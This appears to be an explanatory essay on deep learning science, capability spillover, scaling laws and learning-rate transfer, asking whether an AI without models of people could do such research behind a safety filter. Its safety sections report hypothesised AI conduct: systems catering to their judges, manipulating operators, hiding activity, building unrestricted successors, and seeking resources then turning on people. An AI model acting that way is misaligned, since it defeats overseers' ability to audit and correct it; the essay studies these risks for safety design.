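# How research into why neural networks learn also makes training cheaper, and whether its results could be filtered for safety

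## Deep learning science and the idea of an AI without human models

Deep learning science aims to explain or predict how neural networks train and generalize. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, contains few hand-written rules and gets its abilities through training, which adjusts a very large number of internal values to fit examples. Researchers ask why this works as well as it does, how performance changes as a network grows, and why some settings make training fail. Their findings are often relevant to building better products, though that is not the aim of the research.

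Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, want such a theory partly out of scientific curiosity, since the principles of learning in artificial networks may also help explain brains. They also want to get better performance from a fixed amount of computing and data, train networks faster and tune them less. For safety, they want a theory that could identify the variables that matter for oversight, because a technology that nobody can describe clearly is hard to regulate. It could also support mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs. But the same theory would serve all these purposes, so people who develop it for safety may also give AI developers a cheaper way to build stronger systems.

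One proposed solution is to have an AI system without models of people do the research, and to release only the results that help safety. Whether that could work depends a good deal on how earlier findings in the field led to efficiency gains, and judging those cases requires knowing some technical terms.

### Training, loss and compute

A neural network takes in numbers (an encoded image or piece of text), passes them through a series of layers and outputs a prediction. Each layer multiplies its input by adjustable numbers called weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. Making a network wider or deeper gives it more weights.

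Training is the search for good weights, and the loss measures how bad the model's current predictions are. For a language model, the loss on one word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is about 1.39 when that probability is one quarter and falls to about 0.69 when it is one half. The model's loss on a body of text is the average over its words. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the loss after pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, as a measure of how well the raw model compresses information in text. Researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be once pretraining ends. It leaves out what the model gains from later reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

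The simplest learning rule fits on one line:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here θ stands for all the weights and L for the loss. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the rule moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The length of the step depends on η, the learning rate. A rate that is too low wastes computing, and one that is too high makes the loss fluctuate or grow without limit. The learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples used in each step, are hyperparameters, meaning settings that the developer chooses and the network does not learn. An optimizer is an algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights, and the rule above is the simplest one.

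A network can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorizing them. It generalizes if it also does well on examples it wasn't trained on, so researchers usually report the loss on held-out data.

In this literature, "compute" means the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For language models, a common estimate is C = 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. Training a model with one billion weights on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Compute is a reasonable proxy for the price of a run because hardware and electricity cost money.

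Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training and repeat a run at will, which few other sciences allow. The obstacle to a theory is the complexity of the interactions, especially those that involve real data, which no one has yet been able to describe simply. Simon and colleagues also say that developers still train networks with methods they found largely through trial and error, and that theory plays little part in their daily work.

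### Explanations, recipes and spillover

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, divides useful knowledge into two kinds. According to the official summary, quoted in Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025), propositional knowledge describes regularities in nature and shows why something works, while prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions, drawings or recipes for making it work. Recipes often come from practice and can pass from master to apprentice without any theory. But according to Econlib's account of Mokyr's work, they can run into dead ends because they don't show why they work.

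Research on training can be divided the same way, into explanations of why training behaves as it does and recipes for training better. For example, a finding that each training step changes a layer's output more as the layer gets wider would be an explanation, while "double the width, halve the learning rate" would be a recipe. A single result can contain both, and the recipe can often be derived from the explanation in a line of algebra.

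Capability spillover occurs when research done for understanding or for safety increases what AI developers can achieve or lowers their costs. The fall in costs is easier to measure. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines a training algorithm's efficiency by the compute budget it needs to reach a given level of performance. In the best-known early measurement, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Hardware progress at the pace of Moore's law would have brought an 11-fold improvement over the same years. Figures like this cover all improvements in method, and only some of those can count as spillover from attempts to understand neural networks.

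### Measuring a gain

Researchers usually measure an improvement to a model by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare improvements that different researchers had scored on different benchmarks. If an improved model performs as well as an unimproved one with five times the training compute, the gain is 5.

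*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces this single number with a function of compute. Method B has gain f(C) over method A if B with compute C/f(C) matches the performance of A with compute C. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Loss reached | Operations with A | Operations with B | Gain of B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
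| 2.60 | 8 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 4 |
| 2.48 | 4 × 10²¹ | 8 × 10²⁰ | 5 |
| 2.30 | 8 × 10²² | 1 × 10²² | 8 |

The gain in this example grows with scale, so "B is four times as efficient" is true only of small runs. Even at one budget, the gain can depend on whether the budget is used for A or B. A developer who uses 8 × 10²⁰ operations on A could get the same model from B with a quarter as many. If the developer uses them on B instead, A would need five times as many to produce the same model.

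The efficiency gain from real methods also changes with the target. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. At an easy target, a loss 3.4 above the estimated floor that no model can beat, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. At a harder target, 2.5 above the floor, it was 29 times as efficient. The gain also depends on which older method is the baseline, so a series of new models can show rapid progress against one baseline and none against another. If the older method can't reach the target at any budget, the gain is undefined.

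A gain measured on a few benchmarks also may not apply to other tasks. Davidson and colleagues looked at Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers had taught to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on several benchmarks for facts and arithmetic. The gain was therefore more than 20 on those benchmarks, but access to these tools wouldn't help as much as 20 times more training compute on every task. Gains in pretraining loss usually apply more broadly, which is one reason to prefer them for measuring how much a discovery about training helped.

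### When understanding deserves the credit

A gain that arrives in the same years as a theory does not necessarily come from the theory. Simon and colleagues recall that engineers built working steam engines before thermodynamics existed, and that the engines helped prompt the theory. Early aircraft builders similarly relied on trial and error and the example of birds, but the resulting aerodynamic theory then made better aircraft possible.

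Three tests help tell such cases apart. They come from no published source and are meant only for sorting the historical cases in the following sections.

- Priority: the explanation came before the gain. The steam engine fails here, at least in its early forms.
- Derivation: the recipe follows from the explanation, so that a competent reader who had only the explanation could have written the recipe down. A paper that proposes a method and then offers a few pages of theory in its support does not pass merely because the theory is in the same document.
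- Counterfactual: ordinary trial and error would not soon have found the recipe anyway.

The counterfactual test is the hardest to apply because nobody can rerun history without the explanation, but there is some indirect evidence. If several groups reached the same setting by tuning, the explanation was probably unnecessary. It probably mattered if the whole field kept using a worse setting for years despite having large budgets and every reason to improve it. An explanation can pass other tests, by coming before the recipe and implying it, yet speed up the field by only a few months. This counts as a small spillover, even if the recipe's compute-equivalent gain is large.

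### The case for an AI that does not model people

The idea of an AI without human models comes from a separate discussion about how to keep very capable systems from deceiving or manipulating their operators. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant set it out in the essay *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human model" to mean anything inside an AI system that represents what people want, approve of or do. Most plans for safe AI depend on such models, because a system can't do what people want without learning what that is. Kumar and Garrabrant asked for more work on designs that don't use human models.

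Kumar and Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models is that they make an AI system harder to audit. For example, a system might design the public transport of a new city, and its operators might first test it on data from invented cities. If the system has learned about transport and nothing about its judges, a design that looks good is probably good. A system that has also learned what people approve of might produce designs that look just as good by catering to the judges, and the operators could not easily tell because they have only their own judgment to go by. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies old exam papers instead of the subject. As the student's score rises, it becomes a worse measure of what the student knows.

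They also worried that an ordinary programming error could make a system that represents human preferences in detail pursue their exact opposite. A faulty system without such a representation may still do damage, but its errors will not be about people. OpenAI has described a small accident of the first kind. A code change in a language-model experiment flipped the sign of the reward, and also of a second term that kept the text natural. The model still wrote fluent prose, but it learned to produce exactly the sexually explicit material that human raters had been told to rate lowest.

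Other reasons to avoid human models are more speculative. A system that understands human psychology is better equipped to hide its activity and exploit its operators' mistakes. One that cares about human values gives hostile outsiders something to threaten. A very detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer. Kumar and Garrabrant did not regard their arguments as decisive. They acknowledged that it is unclear how to specify a useful task without human models, and that systems that do model people may perform better.

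Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, made the idea more concrete in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). In the proposal Hubinger calls STEM AI, developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a network's internal workings, to check that it is not reasoning about anything else. Hubinger thought the scientific benefits could be very large, but that a model restricted to these problems might still create another model without that restriction. Hubinger also thought STEM AI would be of little use for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, because its safety depends on the model never reasoning about people, including how to align AI systems with them. STEM AI might therefore produce powerful technology that makes advanced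 AI easier to build but no safer.

The main counterargument concerns oversight. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a long conversation about it between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, then a researcher at DeepMind. People can train a system on its results alone, or they can also judge its reasoning, which lets them correct bad reasoning early. But such feedback contains a lot of information about the people who give it, so the system will learn to model them. Shah, who had not appreciated this point before the conversation, estimated that the feedback would increase how much a physics system models people by perhaps tenfold, but admitted making up the number. For a sales or marketing system, which needs to know about people anyway, Shah put the increase closer to one percent.

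If people oversee a system's reasoning, the system learns about people, but without that oversight it has to discover how to reason by something like evolution and may end up with methods no human can follow. Garrabrant thought both risks were real but different in kind. The argument for accepting the second was that a clear boundary is easier to enforce. With good enough tools, an overseer might be able to tell whether a model is thinking about physics or about people, but telling whether a model that thinks about people is doing so honestly or planning to manipulate them looked hopeless to Garrabrant.

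Shah was more optimistic about oversight and remained unpersuaded. Shah thought a STEM system somewhat more capable than humans might well be the safer option, but a far more capable one would have reason to seek resources, would learn about the people around it while doing so, and could then turn on them. Shah also judged a plan that builds on human oversight to be more than a hundred times more likely to work. Neither side had experimental evidence, and much of the disagreement depended on how much each trusted future transparency tools.

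### Deep learning science as a job for such a system

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in a virtual environment generated by a program is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Deep learning science offers many suitable training problems, called synthetic tasks, which a program generates without human-written data. In modular addition, a network receives two numbers and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number. In a recall task, it reads a list of pairs, then is given one item and must supply its partner. The program can generate unlimited examples, each with its correct answer.

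An AI researcher confined to this world would train small networks on such tasks, vary their width, depth and hyperparameters, and look for laws that predict the results. This work is easier to specify and audit than usual. The assignment doesn't have to describe what people want, since "predict the final loss of the next hundred runs to within one percent" is already a complete specification. People can repeat the runs and check the prediction, whatever the system may have learned about its judges. The work also partly answers Hubinger's complaint about STEM AI, because knowledge of how networks learn is useful for alignment, and a system can acquire some of it without thinking about people.

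Deep learning science is an imperfect fit for an AI without human models. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it. The networks that matter most for safety learn from human language, and a law that holds for modular addition may not hold for them. Garrabrant and Shah agreed that reasoning about agents in general, not only about humans, should probably be off limits too. Such a system could therefore study why a network suddenly generalizes, but not why a network might deceive its trainers.

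An AI without human models would be a poor judge of what to publish. Deciding whether a finding will help safety more than product development requires predicting what laboratories and engineers will do with it, which takes a model of people. People or some other system would therefore have to run an output filter, a procedure that releases some results and withholds the rest.

### The four premises of the filter

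The case for filtering the output rests on four premises.

1. Separability: results have parts that serve safety on their own, without the parts that make training cheaper.
2. Recognition: whoever runs the filter can identify those parts before release.
3. No cheap reconstruction: a reader cannot rebuild the withheld parts from the released ones at little cost.
4. Restraint: whoever holds the withheld parts does not use them.

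Separability would fail if, for instance, a theory of learning rates improved safety only by making training more predictable, since that would also make training cheaper. Recognition requires foresight, because a finding that looks harmless when released can become a training recipe years later. Restraint is needed because a company that runs the system still has the results it withholds from the public, and it would gain a private advantage by using those recipes for its own models.

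The premise about reconstruction is in tension with the derivation test. If a recipe follows from an explanation in a few steps, there is a strong case for crediting the gain to understanding, but an engineer who reads the explanation can also derive the recipe, so withholding it causes very little delay. If finding the recipe took a long and expensive search even after the explanation was known, a filter could release the explanation and still withhold something valuable.

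## Scaling laws and how to divide compute between model size and data

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and compute. Developers rely on these formulas because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once, and must choose its size before they know how well it will perform. In 2022, measurements showed that the largest language models had far too many weights for the amount of text they were trained on. Developers who corrected the balance got better models for the same money. This research made training cheaper, but it consisted of measurement, and nobody yet knows why the formulas hold.

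### How researchers measure a scaling law

Researchers train many models of the same design, most of them small, and vary the number of weights N (also called parameters) and the number of training tokens D. They record each model's final loss and look for a formula that fits all the results. A power law usually fits well, which means that multiplying N by ten always divides the avoidable part of the loss by the same number. If that number is 2, a model with ten times the weights has half the avoidable loss, and one with a hundred times the weights has a quarter. Researchers then use the formula to predict the loss of models much larger than any in the experiment.

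Even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Several early fits left out this minimum loss. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted results from six models in Pythia, an openly released family of language models. Leaving out the minimum changed the exponent, which sets how fast the loss falls, by nearly a factor of two. An error of that size makes a forecast over several orders of magnitude badly wrong.

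### The first estimate favoured larger models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. With enough data and training, doubling the number of weights cut the loss by about 5%. The network's shape had only a slight effect on the loss, even when the ratio of width to depth varied 40-fold, so a developer could plan a run using just the number of weights N, the number of training tokens D and the compute C.

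Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations. To make a prediction, the network uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or about 2N operations. Computing the gradients takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on less text.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers took this advice, and in the two years after GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, its competitors grew much larger on about the same amount of text. The largest was Megatron-Turing NLG,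 with 530 billion weights and 270 billion tokens.

### Deriving the best split

The formula that later became standard comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss after training. E is the lowest possible loss, that of an ideal predictor of this kind of text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N weights, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers fit E, A, B, α and β to the results of training runs.

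The best split is the pair N and D with the lowest loss among all pairs that cost the same. Since C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), and substituting this leaves a loss that depends only on N:

L(N) = E + A N^(−α) + B (6N/C)^β

At the minimum the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA N^(−α−1) + βB (6/C)^β N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back gives a simple condition:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

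The left side is the rate at which the loss falls as N grows by a small percentage, and the right side is the same rate for D. If the left side were larger, the developer could lower the loss by moving compute from data to size. Solving for N and D gives

N(best) = G (C/6)^a and D(best) = (1/G) (C/6)^b,

where a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The exponents a and b always add up to 1. If α equals β, both exponents are one half, so with four times the compute, the model should be twice as large and trained on twice as much text. Kaplan and colleagues found a value of 0.73 for a, which would mean that β is nearly three times α.

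### Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated a in three ways.

For their first method, they trained each of a fixed set of model sizes four times, varying the length of training and its learning-rate schedule. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which run had the lowest loss so far. A power law fitted to the sizes of those models gave a = 0.50. For the second method, they chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of many sizes at each. Very small models had too few weights and very large ones saw too little data, so the loss at each budget was lowest at a size in between. These nine sizes gave a = 0.49. For the third method, they fitted the five-constant formula to all the final losses and used the derivation above, which gave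 a = 0.46.

All three results implied that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, and that Gopher, DeepMind's largest language model, should have been about a quarter of its size and trained on about four times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of roughly those proportions and named it Chinchilla. The published constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28) give the following predictions.

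| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens, D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Operations, 6ND | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Size penalty, A/N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data penalty, B/D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's data penalty was nearly five times its size penalty. Chinchilla gave up a little on size and gained much more on data.

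Chinchilla beat Gopher on almost every test, despite the seemingly small difference of 0.05. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of reasoning and language tasks, it scored 65.1 percent compared with 54.4. It also cost less to run because it was a quarter of the size.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing compute differently between model size and data. Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer and stored its weights more precisely during training, and both changes helped in smaller experiments. Its training text was four times as large, so it was more likely to include some of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment at a smaller budget of 10²¹ operations. The best model size for that budget was 4.68 billion weights by Kaplan and colleagues'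 estimate and 2.86 billion by the new one. Of two models trained close to these sizes, the smaller reached a lower loss.

### Why the first estimate was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' learning rate schedule, but later work showed that the schedule accounts for little of the difference in a. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every model, so their shorter runs stopped before the rate had come down, which raised the loss.

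Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the old result, then removed its suspected faults one at a time. They used more than 900 training runs and models of up to 901 million weights. These are the exponents they found on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text.

| Change, added to those above it | Exponent a |
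|---|---|
| Setup close to that of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 |
| Count the cost of the network's last layer | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no learning-rate decay | 0.497 |

The last layer of a language model turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the compute this layer uses, which is about 10 percent of the total for the larger models but up to 90 percent for the smallest.

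Warmup, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises from near zero, took 3,000 steps in every run, or about 1.6 billion tokens. Many small models should have finished training before that point, so they had to train on more than the best amount of text to complete the warmup. This made the best amount of data look too large at small compute budgets and made it appear to grow too slowly as budgets increased. The fixed batch size caused a similar distortion, because at half a million tokens per step the smallest runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues found that correcting these problems improved the small models a good deal and the large ones only slightly, but a few badly trained models at one end of a graph are enough to change the slope of the fitted line.

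*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues counted weights. Their N left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers the network can work with, because models of different depths then fell on a single curve. Embeddings are a negligible part of a very large model, but about half of a model with 20 million weights. Pearce and Song assumed the Chinchilla formula was true, restated it without embeddings, and simulated models in the size range Kaplan and colleagues had used, which gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all the weights and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

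The two papers weight the causes of the error differently, partly because they explain different exponents. Porian and colleagues started from 0.88, the exponent Kaplan and colleagues found before correcting for batch size, while Pearce and Song started from the corrected 0.73. Both papers agree that the learning-rate schedule was not the main cause, so Hoffmann and colleagues were right about how to divide compute but wrong about why the earlier rule failed.

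### The error in the Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues had also made a mistake. Their formula implied about 70 tokens per weight at Chinchilla's budget, but they had used 20 to train Chinchilla, in line with their first two methods. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to explain the discrepancy. They did not have the original data, so they recovered usable results for 240 runs from the position and colour of the points in a graph in the original paper.

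| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.4 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| a = β/(α+β) | 0.454 | 0.513 |

The program that fitted the original constants stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the result small enough to trigger its stopping rule. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains the original claim that a lay between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text also inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent for a typical dataset.

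The corrected formula implies about 20 tokens per weight, as the other two methods did, so the mistake did not affect the practical advice, but it did exaggerate the benefit. With the corrected constants, the predicted losses are 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a gap about half as large as before. The same formula implies that a model with the best split between size and data could have matched Gopher with about half the compute. A published estimate of the efficiency gain is higher, at 3.7-fold.

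Even the corrected formula is only a convenient approximation. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the same Chinchilla data with a small neural network and nearly halved the error on held-out runs. When they fitted each model size separately, β mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, although the formula treats it as a constant. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that cut the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two-thirds on one large set of runs. Its advantage over the Chinchilla formula was slight when both models and datasets were far outside the fitted range.

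### Practice since Chinchilla

Training on twenty tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers also pay to run a model after training. Many therefore train smaller models on many more tokens per weight, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

The corrected formula predicts that a model with 35 billion weights, half as many as Chinchilla, would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens to reach the same loss, or about 100 per weight. Training would cost 30 percent more, but each token of output would cost half as much. The developer would recover the extra cost after the model had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens, which a popular model can easily do. Developers can still use the scaling law to choose a model's size, but to minimize the combined cost of training and use instead of the cost of training alone.

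Sparse models need a different formula. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, called experts, so the model can store far more weights than it uses on any one token. Training compute depends mainly on the number of weights used per token, but the loss also depends on the total number, and a single N can't represent both. In early measurements, adding experts seemed to help less as models grew. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that those experiments, like those of Kaplan and colleagues, had used a fixed number of training tokens and so may have underestimated the benefit.

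The supply of text is another limit. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with one trillion weights should train on 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion weights on 216 trillion. A developer who runs out of text can keep adding weights, but the loss will never fall below E + B/D^β. The developer can also repeat the data, but the formula doesn't predict how much a second pass would lower the loss, because nearly all the runs behind it used each token at most once. The best number of tokens per weight also depends on the quality of the text. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a replication in which better data lowered it.

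The formula also leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. The model then learns from its own attempts at tasks, so there is no fixed stock of tokens to count as D, and developers can't use the ratio of twenty tokens per weight to decide how much compute to give this stage. They also care about the model's success rate, which can't go above 100 percent, so a curve that flattens out near a ceiling is a more natural choice than a power law. Developers have to fit that curve separately for each mixture of tasks.

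### Whether understanding produced the gain

Chinchilla passes the test of priority if a measured regularity counts as understanding, because Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split between model size and data before they trained the improved model. It also passes the derivation test, since differentiating the fitted loss formula once gives the split in terms of its five constants. Their second method didn't need the formula, because they could read the best model size directly from the lowest point of each loss curve.

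It is harder to tell whether the gain would have come without this research. For two years, well-funded laboratories trained models that were several times too large for the compute they used. Trial and error did not correct this, because nobody trains a model of that size ten times to compare the results. This suggests that the new measurement mattered. But the laboratories were following an earlier scaling law, so part of the gain undid a loss that earlier research had caused. Some group would probably have noticed the mistake before long, since other groups later measured a similar balance between model size and data. Porian and colleagues also showed that the 2020 experiment would have given the right answer with better-tuned small models.

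These results did not require knowing why power laws hold. Hoffmann and colleagues did offer a theoretical argument for the form of their equation, and known results for simpler settings suggested exponents of about one half for both the size and the data penalty. But they used the fitted values, which were 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. A developer who used the theoretical exponents would have predicted much faster progress than has occurred.

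This is a difficult case for an output filter because the formula that safety researchers would use to forecast future models also shows how to train them cheaply, and the two uses are hard to separate. Withholding the constants would not have helped much. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered them from the colours in a graph. Others could also have estimated them from training runs much smaller than Chinchilla's, since even the largest runs in the second method used about half a percent of its compute.

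### Theories of the exponents

Explaining the power laws might prove more useful than measuring them. The corrected constants imply that the avoidable loss falls as C^−0.178, where C is compute, when compute is divided ideally between model size and data. Halving that loss then takes about 49 times as much compute. If a better method raised the exponent to 0.20, halving the loss from the same starting point would take 32 times as much, which is less by a factor of about 1.5. After a second halving, the total saving would be a factor of about 2.3, and it would keep growing with scale.

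The mathematician Daniel Murfet, who works on singular learning theory, wrote that better theoretical understanding "could increase scaling exponents" or make it possible to get abilities such as learning from examples in a prompt in smaller systems. Singular learning theory uses the geometry of the loss to try to explain what networks learn. Murfet compared its possible role to that of thermodynamics, which led to better steam engines once they had become too complex to improve by tinkering. Murfet considered the risk worth taking because he thought people already know enough to build very capable AI but not enough to align it. He presented these as personal views and acknowledged that singular learning theory is not yet a theory of deep learning and may never become one.

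Simon and colleagues concluded in 2026 that no framework can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings from the data and the design of the network. Some explanations trace the exponents to the data. For example, word frequencies follow a power law, and if a model learns common patterns before rare ones, the power law in its loss might come from the one in word frequencies.

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data has to contain a power law for the loss to follow one. They generated sequences by walking at random through a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, with no power law in its structure. Small transformers learned to predict the next point, and their loss still followed power laws in both model size and amount of data, with exponents of about 1.03 and 0.75. The data therefore doesn't need to contain a power law, but one may still set the exponents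 for language, since these transformers had only two layers and the task was far simpler than predicting text. The experiment would also suit an AI without models of humans.

They then made the data gradually more like language. When the sequences reproduced only how often one word follows another in English text, the exponent for model size was about 0.98. It fell to 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer language model and to 0.50 for text from a two-layer one. The exponent for data stayed close to 0.5 throughout. So the complexity of the data affects how much a larger model helps, but these measurements don't predict the exponent for a new dataset.

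*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) makes such a prediction for the case where data is the only limit. Its argument starts from the fact that words are less correlated the further apart they are. Suppose the correlation between two tokens falls as n^−δ, where n is the distance between them. In a sample of D tokens, chance produces false correlations of about D^(−1/2), and a model can't learn a real correlation weaker than this noise. The greatest distance it can use therefore grows as D^(1/(2δ)).

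Longer context also makes the next token easier to predict. If uncertainty about that token falls towards its floor as n^−γ, where n is the context length, then setting n to the greatest usable distance gives an avoidable loss proportional to D^(−γ/(2δ)). This assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the text within that distance well.

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, γ was 0.325 and δ was 0.88, giving a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. The losses of transformers trained on the two datasets agreed with these predictions within the margin of error almost everywhere. Cagnetta and colleagues did not adjust any constant to fit the predictions to the losses.

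The result is impressive but narrow. The usable distance in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, while leading models handle more than 100,000. The theory covers the exponent for data but not for model size. It also still requires training models, because Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate γ from trained models' losses.

If the theory holds at larger scales, it would partly contradict Murfet's hope, because the statistics of the text would fix the data exponent for a broad class of networks. A better design within that class could lower the loss only by a constant factor. But engineers would also know from the theory that a better method has to learn long-range structure before simple correlations rise above the noise. Cagnetta and colleagues note that another kind of network already does this on artificial hierarchical data.

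It is also unclear how much past progress came from better exponents. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) allowed the exponents to change over time in some of its statistical models and found the effect negligible. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) interprets later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues as evidence that much of the progress did raise the exponent. If so, dangerous results are harder to recognize because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, an innovation whose benefit grows with scale may look modest in small experiments. A filter operator who tested a new finding only on small models could mistake it for harmless and release it, and large developers would benefit most.

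## Hyperparameter transfer and the maximal update parameterization

A scaling law predicts how good a large model will be if its developer sets the hyperparameters well. The learning rate is hard to set because the best value changes with the size of the network. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple image classifiers of different widths, and the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between width 256 and width 8,192. The widest network performed very badly at the rate that suited the narrowest. Searching for the best rate on a large language model is too expensive because every trial is a full training run.

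Hyperparameter transfer lets a developer tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one, either unchanged or adjusted by a known rule. The best-known rule is the maximal update parameterization, or μP, which sets how the initial weights and learning rates should change with the network's width. It came out of a mathematical question about infinitely wide networks, so it is the clearest candidate in deep learning science for an explanation that led to a practical training method.

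### Frozen features

Theorists study infinitely wide networks because random effects average out in them, which makes the mathematics easier. An early analysis of how such networks train, the neural tangent kernel of 2018, showed that under its assumed scaling of weights and learning rates, the network's features (the patterns of activity in its hidden layers) barely change during training. The network still fits its examples by making many tiny changes to its weights, and a linear approximation around the starting point describes the whole process.

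Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, recounts that because practical networks learn features, Greg Yang and Edward Hu looked for parameterizations that would let an infinitely wide network learn them too. A parameterization is a set of rules for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width. The neural tangent rules, rather than width itself, cause features to freeze. Under μP, the features in every layer change as much as they can without growing out of control, and the amount of change doesn't depend on width.

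Hyperparameter transfer was a by-product of research into why neural networks learn. If each training step changes a wide network and a very wide one in the same way, the same learning rate should be best for both.

### Deriving the rule

Take a hidden layer of width n. Each of its outputs is a sum over n inputs:

h(i) = Σ W(i,j) x(j), summed over j = 1, …, n

Suppose each input x(j) is about 1 in size. μP requires that the size of the output h(i) and the amount training changes it each stay roughly constant as n grows.

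Before training, the weights are random and independent of the inputs, so about half the terms in the sum are positive and half are negative. Most of them cancel, and the sum of n such terms is only about √n times as large as one term. Each weight should therefore start at a size of about 1/√n (a variance of 1/n), which is already standard practice.

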